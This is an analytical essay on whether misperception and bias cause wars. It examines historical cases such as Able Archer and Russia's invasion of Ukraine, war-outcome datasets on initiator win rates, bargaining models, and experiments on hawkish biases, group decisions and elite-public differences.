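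Miles also cites an incident from that September, when a satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed the alarm. The Conversation presents Petrov as breaking protocol by not telling his superiors. Miles writes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion immediately, and takes this as a sign that it did not expect an attack. But officers might also have distrusted the warning system because it was only a year old.

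Soviet leaders did fear American military superiority. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, said privately that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. This fear doesn't show that he mistook the exercise for an attack. American officials who thought the Russians had panicked are also poor witnesses to what the Russians believed. Nobody attacked, so no error led to a decision for war. At most, misreading the exercise contributed to some local alerts.

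The shooting down of the airliner that same autumn is a better example of a necessary error. The KGB's foreign intelligence chief told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, that the Soviet authorities had been convinced the plane was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have shot it down if they had known it carried passengers. He had an interest in saying so, even in private. But on 24 November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace, which suggests it regarded the shooting as a mistake.

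### Which signals leaders and intelligence services trust

Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody intended one. His view of Soviet intentions changed later, largely through meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how such judgments form. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany, and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Reagan's second term. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

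She tested three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. In the first, they look at its military strength. In the second, they look at actions that a state with different aims would be less willing to take, such as invading a country or signing a treaty that limits its weapons. In the third, leaders rely on vivid information and their own theories, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring.

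The evidence fits the last account best. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues gave great weight to Hitler's private assurances and to his tone and mood in meetings. Britain's military chiefs counted German forces instead. In late 1937 they thought Germany probably would not consider its army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. American intelligence also inferred Soviet intentions largely from weapons. Analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates to judge Soviet intentions.

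Even a rival's costly actions didn't make leaders agree about its intentions. Carter drastically changed his view of the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, likewise didn't change his mind after Gorbachev's concessions. In Kydd's model of the spiral, a government becomes less suspicious when a rival does something a greedy state would be unlikely to do. Yarhi-Milo found officials who did not do this while in office.

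Leaders sometimes had good reason to set their analysts' estimates aside. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to allow that the president might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than he did, since Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner hadn't. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, because that would have required knowing what the adversaries intended. The observers she studied were all officials of Western democracies. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs may have counted divisions partly because that was their job.

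### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Before February 2022, American intelligence warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but French intelligence was more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that the French services had thought Russia would not attempt a conquest because it would be too costly. Their view of the cost was right, but they mistakenly assumed that Vladimir Putin shared it.

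The evidence that Putin expected a quick victory is fairly good. Russian troops attacked along several fronts at once and advanced on Kyiv, then withdrew from around the capital within six weeks. Two days into the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published and soon deleted an article written as if Russia had already won. In a Harvard Gazette interview that spring, *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer also thought the invasion had been less successful than Putin anticipated. But leaders can plan a quick campaign without being confident it will work, as the debate over 1914 shows, and an editor who prepares a victory article may know nothing about the odds.

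In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he wanted to control Ukraine. In December his government demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and pull back forces from Eastern Europe. Those demands could have come from fear of NATO, a wish to dominate the region, or both. Neither the essay nor the demands show how difficult he expected the war to be. But his aims and his optimism may have had a common source, since a leader who believes that Ukrainians are really Russians has less reason to expect them to fight.

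Overconfidence almost certainly contributed to the invasion and shaped the plan of attack. Without it, Russia might not have tried to seize Kyiv with the forces it sent. We don't know whether Putin would instead have fought a smaller war, waited or attacked with a larger army. Russia kept fighting for years after its first plan failed, but this is weak evidence that he wanted Ukraine enough to accept a long war from the beginning. Kertzer expected a leader who was doing worse than he had hoped to take greater risks, so the failure itself may have made Putin more willing to keep fighting.

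Documents could narrow these possibilities, but Russia has not opened the records of Putin's private discussions, the security services' reports on Ukraine or the final war plan. Officials who know what his advisers told him cannot speak freely. Historians can compare what Saddam told his officials with what he told the world, but they can't yet do the same for Putin.

### The limits of case studies

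Historians who study Iraq know that it had no weapons of mass destruction, which makes it hard to see the evidence as it looked in 2002. The cleansed site and the obstructed inspections now look like signs of a frightened regime, but they would look different if investigators had found a hidden stockpile. Hindsight also makes the dissenters who were right about the aluminium tubes stand out from all the dissenters who turned out to be wrong.

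Historians who choose cases because they ended in war also can't tell from those cases whether misperception makes war more likely. Suppose that 10 of 100 crises end in war, and that historians find serious misperceptions in 9 of those 10. If they would also find serious misperceptions in 81 of the 90 peaceful crises, war follows 10 percent of the time with or without misperception. If they would find them in only 45 of the peaceful crises, war follows in 9 of the 54 crises with misperception (about 17 percent) and in 1 of the 46 without it (about 2 percent). The 10 wars look the same in both scenarios, so studying them more closely wouldn't show which is true.

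Scholars have written far fewer studies of misperception in crises that ended peacefully, and these tend to concern famous near misses. Able Archer shows how unreliable such a set of cases can be. Miles observes that so few are known that reinterpreting one noticeably changes the overall picture. He also found that scholars who relied on Western documents were more likely to describe a near disaster than those who had used Soviet-bloc archives.

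The archives that open are not a random sample either. Historians can study Saddam's tapes because the United States overthrew him, and East German intelligence files because East Germany no longer exists. Governments that lose wars or collapse may have misjudged their rivals more often than governments that survive and keep their archives closed.

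## What counts of many wars can show

Historians who depend on open archives can study only some wars closely, but the winners of other wars are also known. In *Is War Rational?*, a working paper dated February 2005, Lindley and Schildkraut used war outcomes to test a disagreement between Van Evera and the political scientist Richard Betts. Van Evera argued that misperception and miscalculation explain most wars, and Betts replied that states usually fight because the stakes are worth a war. Lindley and Schildkraut counted how often the initiator had won in 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

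Initiators' win rate is evidence about their judgment only if we know what they wanted. Lindley and Schildkraut assumed that states start wars intending to win, so they took a victory to show that the initiator had calculated reasonably well, and a defeat to show that it had miscalculated or misperceived something. They counted even a perfect calculation from incomplete information as a miscalculation if it led to results the leader hadn't intended. So their measure can't distinguish an overconfident general from a careful one whose enemy had a secret ally.

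### How often initiators win

The study averaged the win rates from two standard datasets, the Correlates of War and the Militarized Interstate Disputes. The Correlates of War lists a winner more often. Where this table gives two numbers, the first comes from the Correlates of War.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1991 | 79 | 48 or 39 | 24 | 55% |
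| 1815–1900 | 32 | 25 or 22 | 7 or 6 | 73% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 23 or 17 | 17 or 18 | 43% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 8 or 7 | 9 | 33% |

Lindley and Schildkraut concluded that miscalculation and misperception now dominate decisions for war. At one point they mention a 67 percent loss rate for initiators since 1945, but this counts draws as defeats. Initiators lost 9 of the 23 wars in that period, or 39 percent. The other wars they failed to win ended in ties, compromises or unclear results, which may have given some initiators part of what they wanted.

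Bueno de Mesquita had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. He found that initiators won 42 of 58 wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72 percent, and took this as a sign that wars are purposeful. Lindley and Schildkraut put the figure at only 58.5 percent for the years up to 1974. They suggest that later revisions to the data or different rules for identifying the initiator may explain the gap.

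The count stops in 1991 because the Correlates of War list available in 2005 did, according to Lindley and Schildkraut's *Technical Appendix*. Weisiger used a later list of 103 wars that includes Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, but it doesn't simply extend the table, because he was studying how long and deadly wars are and split the largest ones into separate conflicts. The post-1945 group has only 23 wars, so a few newer ones could change the initiators' success rate a good deal. In the Correlates of War coding, eight more victories for initiators would raise the rate from 35 to 52 percent, and eight more failures would lower it to 26 percent.

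Wars that involve great powers show a different trend. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study of such wars from 1495 to 1991 by Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray, who found that initiators won 56, 52, 53, 74 and 67 percent of them in the five successive centuries. Initiators therefore did better in the last two of these centuries than in the first three. The two studies can both be right, because many recent initiators were not great powers. Argentina, Somalia and Uganda each started a war after 1945 and lost it. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a change in who starts wars rather than in how well governments judge their chances. But this can't be the whole explanation, since even initiators with at least three times their target's capabilities have won only 42 percent of their wars since 1945.

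Initiators did worse when other states joined after the first day, which happened in 17 of the 79 wars. Lindley and Schildkraut put the initiators' win rate in these wars at 37 percent, but the counts in their table, 7 wins in 17 wars, give 41 percent. Initiators won 5 of the 8 wars in which only they gained partners, and 2 of the 9 in which their targets did. Lindley and Schildkraut interpret this as evidence that initiators misjudge third states, as German leaders did with Britain in 1914. They may be right, but some states may join a war because the initiator is already losing. Targets gained partners in only 9 of the 79 wars, so most initiators who expected their target to fight alone were correct.

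### Who started the war

The two datasets list different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars. In the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, the initiator is the state that took the first military action of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. In the Correlates of War, it is the state that made the first attack in strength. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly used a third rule and counted the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator, because they thought it had really chosen war.

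Their rule also has odd results. Under it, Egypt counts as the initiator in 1956 and 1967, although Israel attacked; Russia in 1904, although Japan attacked; and the Ottoman Empire in 1911, although Italy attacked. The attacker won all four wars, so the study records each as a defeat for the initiator. This is a problem for a test of judgment, because a government that orders an attack has more clearly acted on a judgment about the outcome than one that merely wants a border moved.

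The totals don't depend much on this choice. Counting the state that first attacked in strength as the initiator reverses the results of five post-1945 wars, but raises the number of wins only from 8 to 9. Over the whole period, other combinations of rules give win rates between 46 and 62 percent, and all show a decline after 1900.

### From a lost war to a misjudged one

Chance could account for some of the poor record since 1945. If we treat the 23 wars as independent trials with the same chance of success, 8 wins are compatible with a true win rate of about 19 to 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so initiators might have had an even chance. For the 25 wins in 32 wars up to 1900, the range is 61 to 89 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But these ranges are too narrow, because several of the later wars were rounds of the same Arab-Israeli or Indian-Pakistani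 conflict and so were not independent.

Even if we knew that initiators won only a third of the time, it wouldn't follow that they had misjudged their chances. Suppose a government values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and the status quo at 20, and a war would cost it 10. If its chance of winning is p, it does well to fight whenever

100p − 10 > 20,

which means any chance above 30 percent. If a hundred such governments each knew that their chance was one in three, all of them would be right to fight, and about 67 would lose.

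Lindley and Schildkraut accept that some leaders may knowingly start wars they will probably lose. They argue, however, that this could explain the declining win rate only if more initiators now preferred losing or faced worse alternatives to war, and they knew of nobody who claimed that. They also reasonably reject luck as an explanation for the decline, since luck should not favour defenders more in one century than in another. But governments might also accept worse odds because defeat has become less terrible. If the government in the example expected to survive defeat in tolerable shape, and so valued it at 15 instead of 0, it would do well to fight at any chance of winning above about 18 percent. These values are invented, but someone would have to estimate the real ones before calling a win rate too low.

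The study also found that states had kept starting wars at a roughly steady rate since 1920, almost one every two years, and inferred that they weren't learning from the worsening odds. But there were far more states in 1991 than in 1920, so the average state was starting fewer wars.

Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is the best-known case in which a leader may have gone to war without expecting to win. Many writers think President Anwar Sadat knew he couldn't defeat Israel but hoped the fighting would create enough international pressure to get back, through negotiation, the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. One dataset records the war as a defeat for Egypt and the other as a stalemate, yet Egypt recovered the Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty.

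Lindley and Schildkraut answer that Sadat would have preferred to win the territory back by force, and that victory usually serves a leader's purposes, whatever they are, better than defeat. Both points are true, but neither shows that he made a mistake, because he had to choose between a war he would probably lose and leaving the Sinai in Israeli hands. If this account of his thinking is right, war was the better choice.

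Counts of wins and losses can also miss errors made by the winner. A dataset would probably record the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a win for the initiator, even though the American government was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

Kapitonenko, in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, calls a decision to go to war mistaken if it had a negative expected value given the information reasonably available at the time. This is a better standard than judging the decision by its outcome, but it has to include a comparison with the alternatives. A war with an expected value of −5 is still the right choice if peace is worth −20, and Kapitonenko himself says that war is sometimes the least bad option. Applying his standard also requires archival research into what each government knew and wanted, in addition to data on who won.

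### Why it is hard to predict which disputes end in war

Lindley and Schildkraut also treated unpredictable outcomes as a sign of error. They expected the stronger side to win, found that measured strength had become a slightly worse predictor of who won, and inferred that leaders had become more likely to miscalculate. But Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that rational governments would also fight wars that are hard to predict.

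Gartzke's argument starts from Fearon's account of private information. When two governments bargain, they already allow for everything they both know, so fighting must result from something that at least one of them doesn't know. A researcher who has only public information won't know it either. Gartzke compares this to poker. If each player were dealt the same hand every round and everyone knew what it was, the players with poor hands would never bet.

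This suggests another explanation for the finding about strength. If weak states usually give way when the imbalance is obvious, then in many of the wars that do occur, the visible balance of strength will have been a poor predictor of the result.

Gartzke illustrates his argument with two states that dispute $100 and have equal chances of winning a war over it. Fighting would cost state A $20, and only state B knows its own cost. Suppose that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands $70, B keeps $30 by accepting and expects $50 minus its cost by fighting, so it fights whenever its cost is below $20. War breaks out half the time, and A can't tell in advance whether B will fight.

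He concludes that rational states that meet the conditions for war should fight about as often as not, so that predicting which crises become wars would be little better than tossing a coin. His example doesn't support this stronger claim. He assumes that A's best demand is the one that suits the average opponent, but A can do better by asking for less. A demand of $70 is worth

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = $50

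to A on average. If A demands $60, B fights only when its cost is below $10, and the demand is worth

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = $52.50.

War then happens in a quarter of these disputes instead of half. A researcher who knew the range of costs could work out how common war would be, but not which disputes would end in war. Even this limited uncertainty makes it hard to identify the causes of a particular war, because the conditions that preceded it must also have existed in disputes that ended peacefully.

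Large samples are more useful for identifying which states won't fight than which will, because researchers can rule out states that have no quarrel or can't reach each other. Gartzke therefore says that such studies really predict peace.

His argument also suggests a way to look for bias. He quotes Fearon's remark that scholars will be able to predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders have significant cognitive biases. If a statistical model that used only what leaders knew could forecast wars better than the leaders did, they must have neglected or misused some of their information. If the model couldn't, leaders might still be biased, because biases that differ from one leader to the next, or that depend on a leader's advisers, would be hard to detect from outside.

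Gartzke made an exception for commitment problems, since researchers may be able to see a coming shift in power as well as governments can. He expected the resulting wars to be intense but rare, because both sides would foresee a ruinous fight and try to avoid it. He admitted that this was only an assertion.

### Limited wars and very destructive ones

Weisiger later found evidence that such wars are unusually intense. He measured how much the balance of capabilities between the opponents had changed in the ten years before each war, as a rough indicator of whether one side feared further decline. A war would score 0 if the balance had not changed, and 0.5 if a state that had been twice as strong as its rival was now only equal to it.

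He then estimated how wars with small and large shifts would differ if terrain, relative strength and other factors were the same. When the shift was small, the typical war lasted less than two months, about 6 percent of wars went on for more than a year, and under 1 percent killed more than 100,000 soldiers. When the shift was large, the typical war lasted about half a year, over a third went on for more than a year, and about 10 percent killed more than 100,000 soldiers. In wars without signs of a commitment problem, heavier fighting led to quicker settlement, as one would expect if battles correct false optimism.

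Weisiger acknowledges that the indicator is imperfect. The Crimean War gets a low score even though Britain feared what Russia would gain by taking Constantinople. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia gets a high score although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The link between the indicator and destructiveness is also too weak to be statistically convincing before he adjusts for other differences between the wars.

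A large shift in power might also lead to long wars by making attackers overconfident. Stalin's purge of his officers made the Soviet Union look temporarily weak, as the 1979 revolution did Iran. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, but neither got the quick victory it needed. Weisiger stresses that both attackers thought their opportunity would soon pass. They may have been right about that but still badly overestimated how good the opportunity was.

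His case studies show how different causes can combine. He chose three wars at random from different categories of length and intensity, to avoid picking only convenient examples. He attributes the short Anglo-Persian War of 1856–57 to a disagreement about strength or resolve, which bias or private information could produce. He attributes the Franco-Turkish War of 1919–21 to domestic politics, in which leaders may understand the enemy perfectly well but pursue aims that their public wouldn't have chosen.

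The third was the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which killed over half of Paraguay's population. Paraguay attacked Brazil and Argentina because it feared their growing power and emerging alliance. Weisiger finds that it had good reason to fear Argentina but was wrong about Brazil. Of the two, only Brazil then refused to negotiate. So misperception seems to have made the war much harder to end, although Weisiger classifies the war as a commitment problem.

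### What counts as a rational decision

Surveys of individual wars reach equally conflicting conclusions. In *Why Nations Go to War*, a textbook on major wars since 1914, John Stoessinger treats leaders' misperceptions as the most important factor in the outbreak of those wars. Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) also gives false beliefs a central place. But John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that states make most of their major foreign-policy decisions rationally.

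Stoessinger counts cases of false belief, while Mearsheimer and Rosato count rational decisions. They call a decision rational if policymakers based it on a credible theory of how the world works and deliberated about it properly. Such a decision can rest on beliefs that turn out to be false, and it can end in disaster. They classify Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as rational, but not the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

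Judging the German, Japanese and American decisions by who won would reverse all three verdicts, since Germany and Japan lost their wars and the United States quickly defeated Iraq's army. Researchers looking for false beliefs would find an important one in at least the German and American cases. Hitler badly underrated Soviet strength, but his government could still have reached its decision rationally, as Mearsheimer and Rosato claim.

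The choice of cases also matters. Stoessinger's wars are mostly famous ones, and several were disasters for the states that began them. Mearsheimer and Rosato concentrate on decisions that other scholars have called irrational, which makes their findings of good reasoning more impressive. Neither set of cases is a representative sample from which to calculate a rate. Mearsheimer and Rosato also have to decide which theories are credible, and a stricter judge would find fewer rational decisions in the same documents.

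### What share of wars error explains

No one can give a defensible figure for the share of wars that misperception or bias explains. Win rates can't supply one, because they are compatible with very different amounts of error. Suppose that initiators who judge their situation correctly win 60 percent of their wars, and those who misperceive it win 20 percent. An overall win rate of 33 percent would then mean that about two-thirds of initiators had misperceived their situation. But if those who judge correctly win only 40 percent, because some of them knowingly accept poor odds, the same overall rate would mean that only about one-third had misperceived it. The datasets don't show which case is closer to the truth, or how many of the mistaken governments would have fought even if they had judged correctly.

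Any figure would also depend on whether it referred to wars or deaths, since wars lasting less than a year make up 72 percent of the wars in Weisiger's data but only 5 percent of the battle deaths.

Governments' own forecasts would be better evidence than wins and losses, but few are as explicit as the Japanese army's estimate of fifty-fifty in 1904. If historians had such a figure for every initiator since 1945, and the average was 70 percent, a win rate of one-third would be strong evidence that these governments had been too optimistic, whatever they wanted from the war. It still wouldn't prove that governments in general are overconfident. Even if governments overrate and underrate their chances equally often, those that overrate them are more likely to attack, so they will be overrepresented in a list of wars. Researchers would also need the forecasts of governments that considered a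 war and decided against it.

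## Experiments on bias in foreign-policy choices

In an experiment, researchers see every participant's choice, including the peaceful ones that a list of wars leaves out. They can also randomly assign participants to different versions of the same crisis. If many more people choose force in one version, the difference between the versions is almost certainly the reason. But the crises are imaginary, and most participants have never held office.

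### Whether groups correct their members

Kahneman and Renshon identified hawkish biases mainly from experiments on individuals, whereas governments usually make decisions in meetings. Early researchers of "groupthink" studied how meetings can amplify their members' biases. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that governments also design institutions partly to reduce such biases, by making information easier to obtain and ensuring that someone represents competing views.

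Voting won't remove a bias that most members of a group share. Suppose that 40 percent of people choose a risky military operation when a briefing describes the outcomes as lives saved, and 60 percent choose it when the briefing describes the same outcomes as lives lost. If five of these people vote independently, a majority will favour the operation 32 percent of the time after the first briefing and 68 percent after the second. The wording therefore shifts the group's choice by 36 percentage points, compared with 20 for an individual. Voting cancels out errors that differ between members, but someone has to notice a shared error and persuade the others to correct it.

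In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) tested whether discussion has this effect. They put 3,213 people into 771 groups and had others decide alone. Some groups had a leader, and in the rest, members decided as equals.

One task offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, described either as gains or as losses. Amos Tversky and Kahneman made this kind of problem famous in 1981 with a question about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose the same option when it was described as letting 400 people die.

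Another task described an American ship that had sunk off North Korea to test for intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that somebody intended a harmful event. The last task tested for reactive devaluation by attributing a trade proposal to either the United States or China.

Framing and intentionality effects appeared in individuals and in groups, and neither kind of group reduced them significantly. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the others, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Leaders' personal traits didn't reduce the biases either. Reactive devaluation didn't appear among individuals or in groups with a leader. This counts against Kahneman and Renshon's listing of it as a hawkish bias, though the experiment used a trade offer, and people may discount an enemy's peace plan more heavily. The trade task also can't show whether discussion reduces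 reactive devaluation, because individuals didn't show it to begin with.

The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from having a leader. Suppose that half of the 771 groups had a leader, and that half of each kind read each wording. Each of the four combinations would then contain about 193 groups, and the estimated difference in framing effect between groups with and without a leader would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers would probably have detected the benefit if having a leader eliminated a 20-point framing effect, but probably not if it only reduced the effect to 10 points.

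Government meetings also differ from these groups because some participants know things the others don't, whereas nobody in the experiment had inside information about the ship. But having an expert present doesn't guarantee that the group will reach the right conclusion, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

Officials also have careers to protect, unlike volunteers who may never meet again. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a noticeable range of opinion, but many participants perceived groupthink or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. Officials could therefore disagree widely without their leader hearing much of it.

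Groups may also be slower than individuals to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates and changed them less when they received new information. A high first estimate could help keep the peace, because leaders who expect a rival to fight have a reason to offer it better terms. The slow updating is more worrying, because even a risky show of resolve achieves little if the rival's advisers have already made up their minds.

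A group's membership can still affect its decisions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 American officials and studied 2,685 deliberations between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own disposition. The study was observational, and presidents may have called in more hawks when force already looked necessary. If the effect is real, changing the balance between hawks and doves may affect decisions more than assembling people of different backgrounds who share the same bias.

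### Overconfidence and attack

Historians and political scientists have often blamed wars on overconfidence, and the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues tested the idea with a game in 2006. They had 200 volunteers play national leaders in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, each volunteer predicted their own final rank, from first to two-hundredth. The actual ranks had to average 100.5, so the players were overconfident as a group if their predictions averaged much better than that. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) summarised the results, reporting that men, but not women, were overconfident and that more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

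They also acknowledged that some players may have attacked because they were trying to win the game, without thinking that a real leader should do the same. *Dead Certain* replaced the game with three realistic crises on paper. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 130 men, mostly students, decided as president how to handle a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. They could make a concession, negotiate or use force, and the instructions stressed that there was no right answer. In the Latin American case, for example, they could let the leader nationalise American interests, seek compensation, or help a local commander to overthrow him.

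The men rated their chosen policy's likelihood of success from 0 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings tended to choose more aggressive policies. So did conservatives and those who favoured using force against Iraq and Iran in real life.

The study is only a partial replication. Nobody can say whether the imaginary policies would have worked, so, as Johnson and his colleagues acknowledged, it measured confidence and could not show overconfidence. A man who gave his attack an 8 may have been right. It is also unclear whether confidence leads people to choose force, or whether they become confident afterward because they want to feel good about their choice. Because the study included only men, it could not test the difference between men and women found earlier.

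To show that overconfidence causes conflict, researchers have to change people's confidence and measure the effect. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave people either an easy or a hard task, which altered how well they thought they had done compared with others. Pairs then bargained over a sum of money that depended on their relative performance. They failed to agree more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one. This is the best evidence here that confidence itself can prevent a deal, much as mutual optimism does between states. But besides changing confidence, an easy task could leave people in a better mood or less tired. The players were also dividing money, with no war to fear.

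Even a strong effect of this kind wouldn't make overconfidence the usual cause of war. *Uncertainty, Overconfidence, and War* presents a mathematical model in which two sides fight until one surrenders. In this model, overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but overconfident leaders are more likely to start a war and stay in it longer.

Telling people about a bias sometimes helps. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which people who had been told about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better. But in another experiment, making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made the error more pronounced.

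### Taking the other side's perspective

Encouraging leaders to see a dispute from their rival's point of view is an obvious remedy for the misperceptions described by the spiral model. Van Evera recommended it for governments that injure a rival without meaning to. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea on members of the public in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking, in which people don't realise how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side. This thinking was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

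Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, but it often made them favour escalation. The effect depended on what they already believed. This casts serious doubt on the idea that empathy alone can bring peace, because the people with the most negative view of a rival are the ones whose minds most need changing.

Even an accurate picture of the rival can make someone more aggressive. In the earlier example of a first strike, peace was worth 100 to a government, a war in which it struck first was worth 60, and a war in which its neighbour struck first was worth nothing. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her neighbour is greedy and will attack, and assumes that a merely frightened neighbour never would. Waiting is worth 70 to her, so she waits. She then puts herself in the neighbour's place and realises that a peaceful government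 might be frightened enough to attack, with probability 0.2. The chance of an attack is now

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Waiting is worth only 56, so she should strike first. She understands her neighbour better than before and is more dangerous to it.

She might instead realise that her own tanks are causing the fear. If moving them back from the border would cut the chance that a peaceful neighbour attacks from 20 to 5 percent, the overall chance of attack would fall to about 34 percent. Waiting would then be worth about 66, and she would have no reason to strike. Perspective-taking should therefore reduce hostility when people conclude that the rival is afraid and that they can calm it. It will probably increase hostility when they imagine a rival that is greedy, or so frightened that reassurance would come too late.

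People can also imagine the rival's perspective wrongly. In 1950, for example, Acheson assumed that the Chinese saw the United States as he did, an error analysts call mirror imaging. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviews research on culture and cognitive bias in the United States and China, and warns of risks in using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperception. She instead emphasises learning how people in each country tend to perceive their surroundings and the other side's point of view. This seems more promising than asking people to imagine the rival's perspective, since imagination alone supplies no new facts about the rival.

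A government also has to consider more than one audience. During the trade war between the United States and China, Quek ran another experiment, summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page, to test "win frames", which describe backing down as winning. These frames reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for easing the dispute. But when the United States used them for its own retreat, they could make it harder for the Chinese government to de-escalate. An American president who understood only American voters could therefore undermine a compromise by presenting it as a victory.

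### Whether leaders respond like the public

Members of the public made most of the choices in these experiments, but very few of them will ever decide whether to start a war. Kertzer addressed this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and compared how much each of 162 treatments changed the two groups' answers.

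The effects differed significantly between elites and the public in 39 of the 162 comparisons, or 24 percent. About eight would look significant by chance even if the two groups responded identically. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 remained, or 12 percent. He also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public on 1,504 questions. Their opinions were much more alike once he adjusted for demographic differences, which suggests that elites often disagree with the public more because of their demographics than because of what they know about foreign policy.

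Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks but might mean less than it seemed to. When they removed 23 treatments that they thought didn't belong, such as placebos, and combined similar ones, the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose to 23 percent. More importantly, only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they think differently.

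Of the treatments that moved the public, 43 percent had significantly different effects on the public and on elites, compared with 63 percent of those that moved elites. Guntermann and Lenz cautioned that these samples were too small for firm conclusions. Selecting treatments that moved elites also favours those whose effect on elites looked large by chance, which exaggerates the gap. Still, their objection is good, and Kertzer's 12 percent doesn't show that leaders respond like voters on every subject.

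Leaders probably share biases such as framing effects with the public more often than they share its reactions to political arguments. Before correcting for the number of tests, leaders and the public differed significantly in 32 of 90 comparisons. When Guntermann and Lenz excluded treatments that tested well-established psychological biases, 27 of the remaining 66 comparisons showed a significant difference. This means that only 5 of the 24 comparisons involving established biases did (21 percent, against 41 percent of the rest).

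Some of the elite experiments had 50 participants or fewer, which still limits this conclusion. If 25 officials read each version of a crisis, the difference between the groups in the percentage who choose force has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Elites could be half or twice as biased as the public without a study of this size detecting the difference.

Some studies have tested politicians directly. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals affected how both the politicians and the public judged a state's resolve. How believable the politicians found the signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience, so years in office may not protect much against bias.

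Several newer studies combine experiments on the public with evidence about elites. *The Damocles Delusion* uses experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the language of American officials during the Cold War. It finds that people who feel their state is powerful see more threats, apparently because a sense of power makes them rely on intuition. If this is right, leaders of a rising state might be more fearful than leaders of a declining one. The commitment problem would still give the declining state the stronger reason to attack, but the rising state might overreact to its rival's precautions.

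Intuition also seems to favour threats. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, a study of Cold War officials' language and a case study of Reagan. Intuitive thinking was associated with retaliation and the deterrence model, and careful thinking with diplomacy. This suggests that leaders would benefit from slowing down in a crisis, as few did in July 1914. But quick judgments can be correct, and the researchers consider the intuitive preference for deterrence reasonably well suited to the world in which it evolved.

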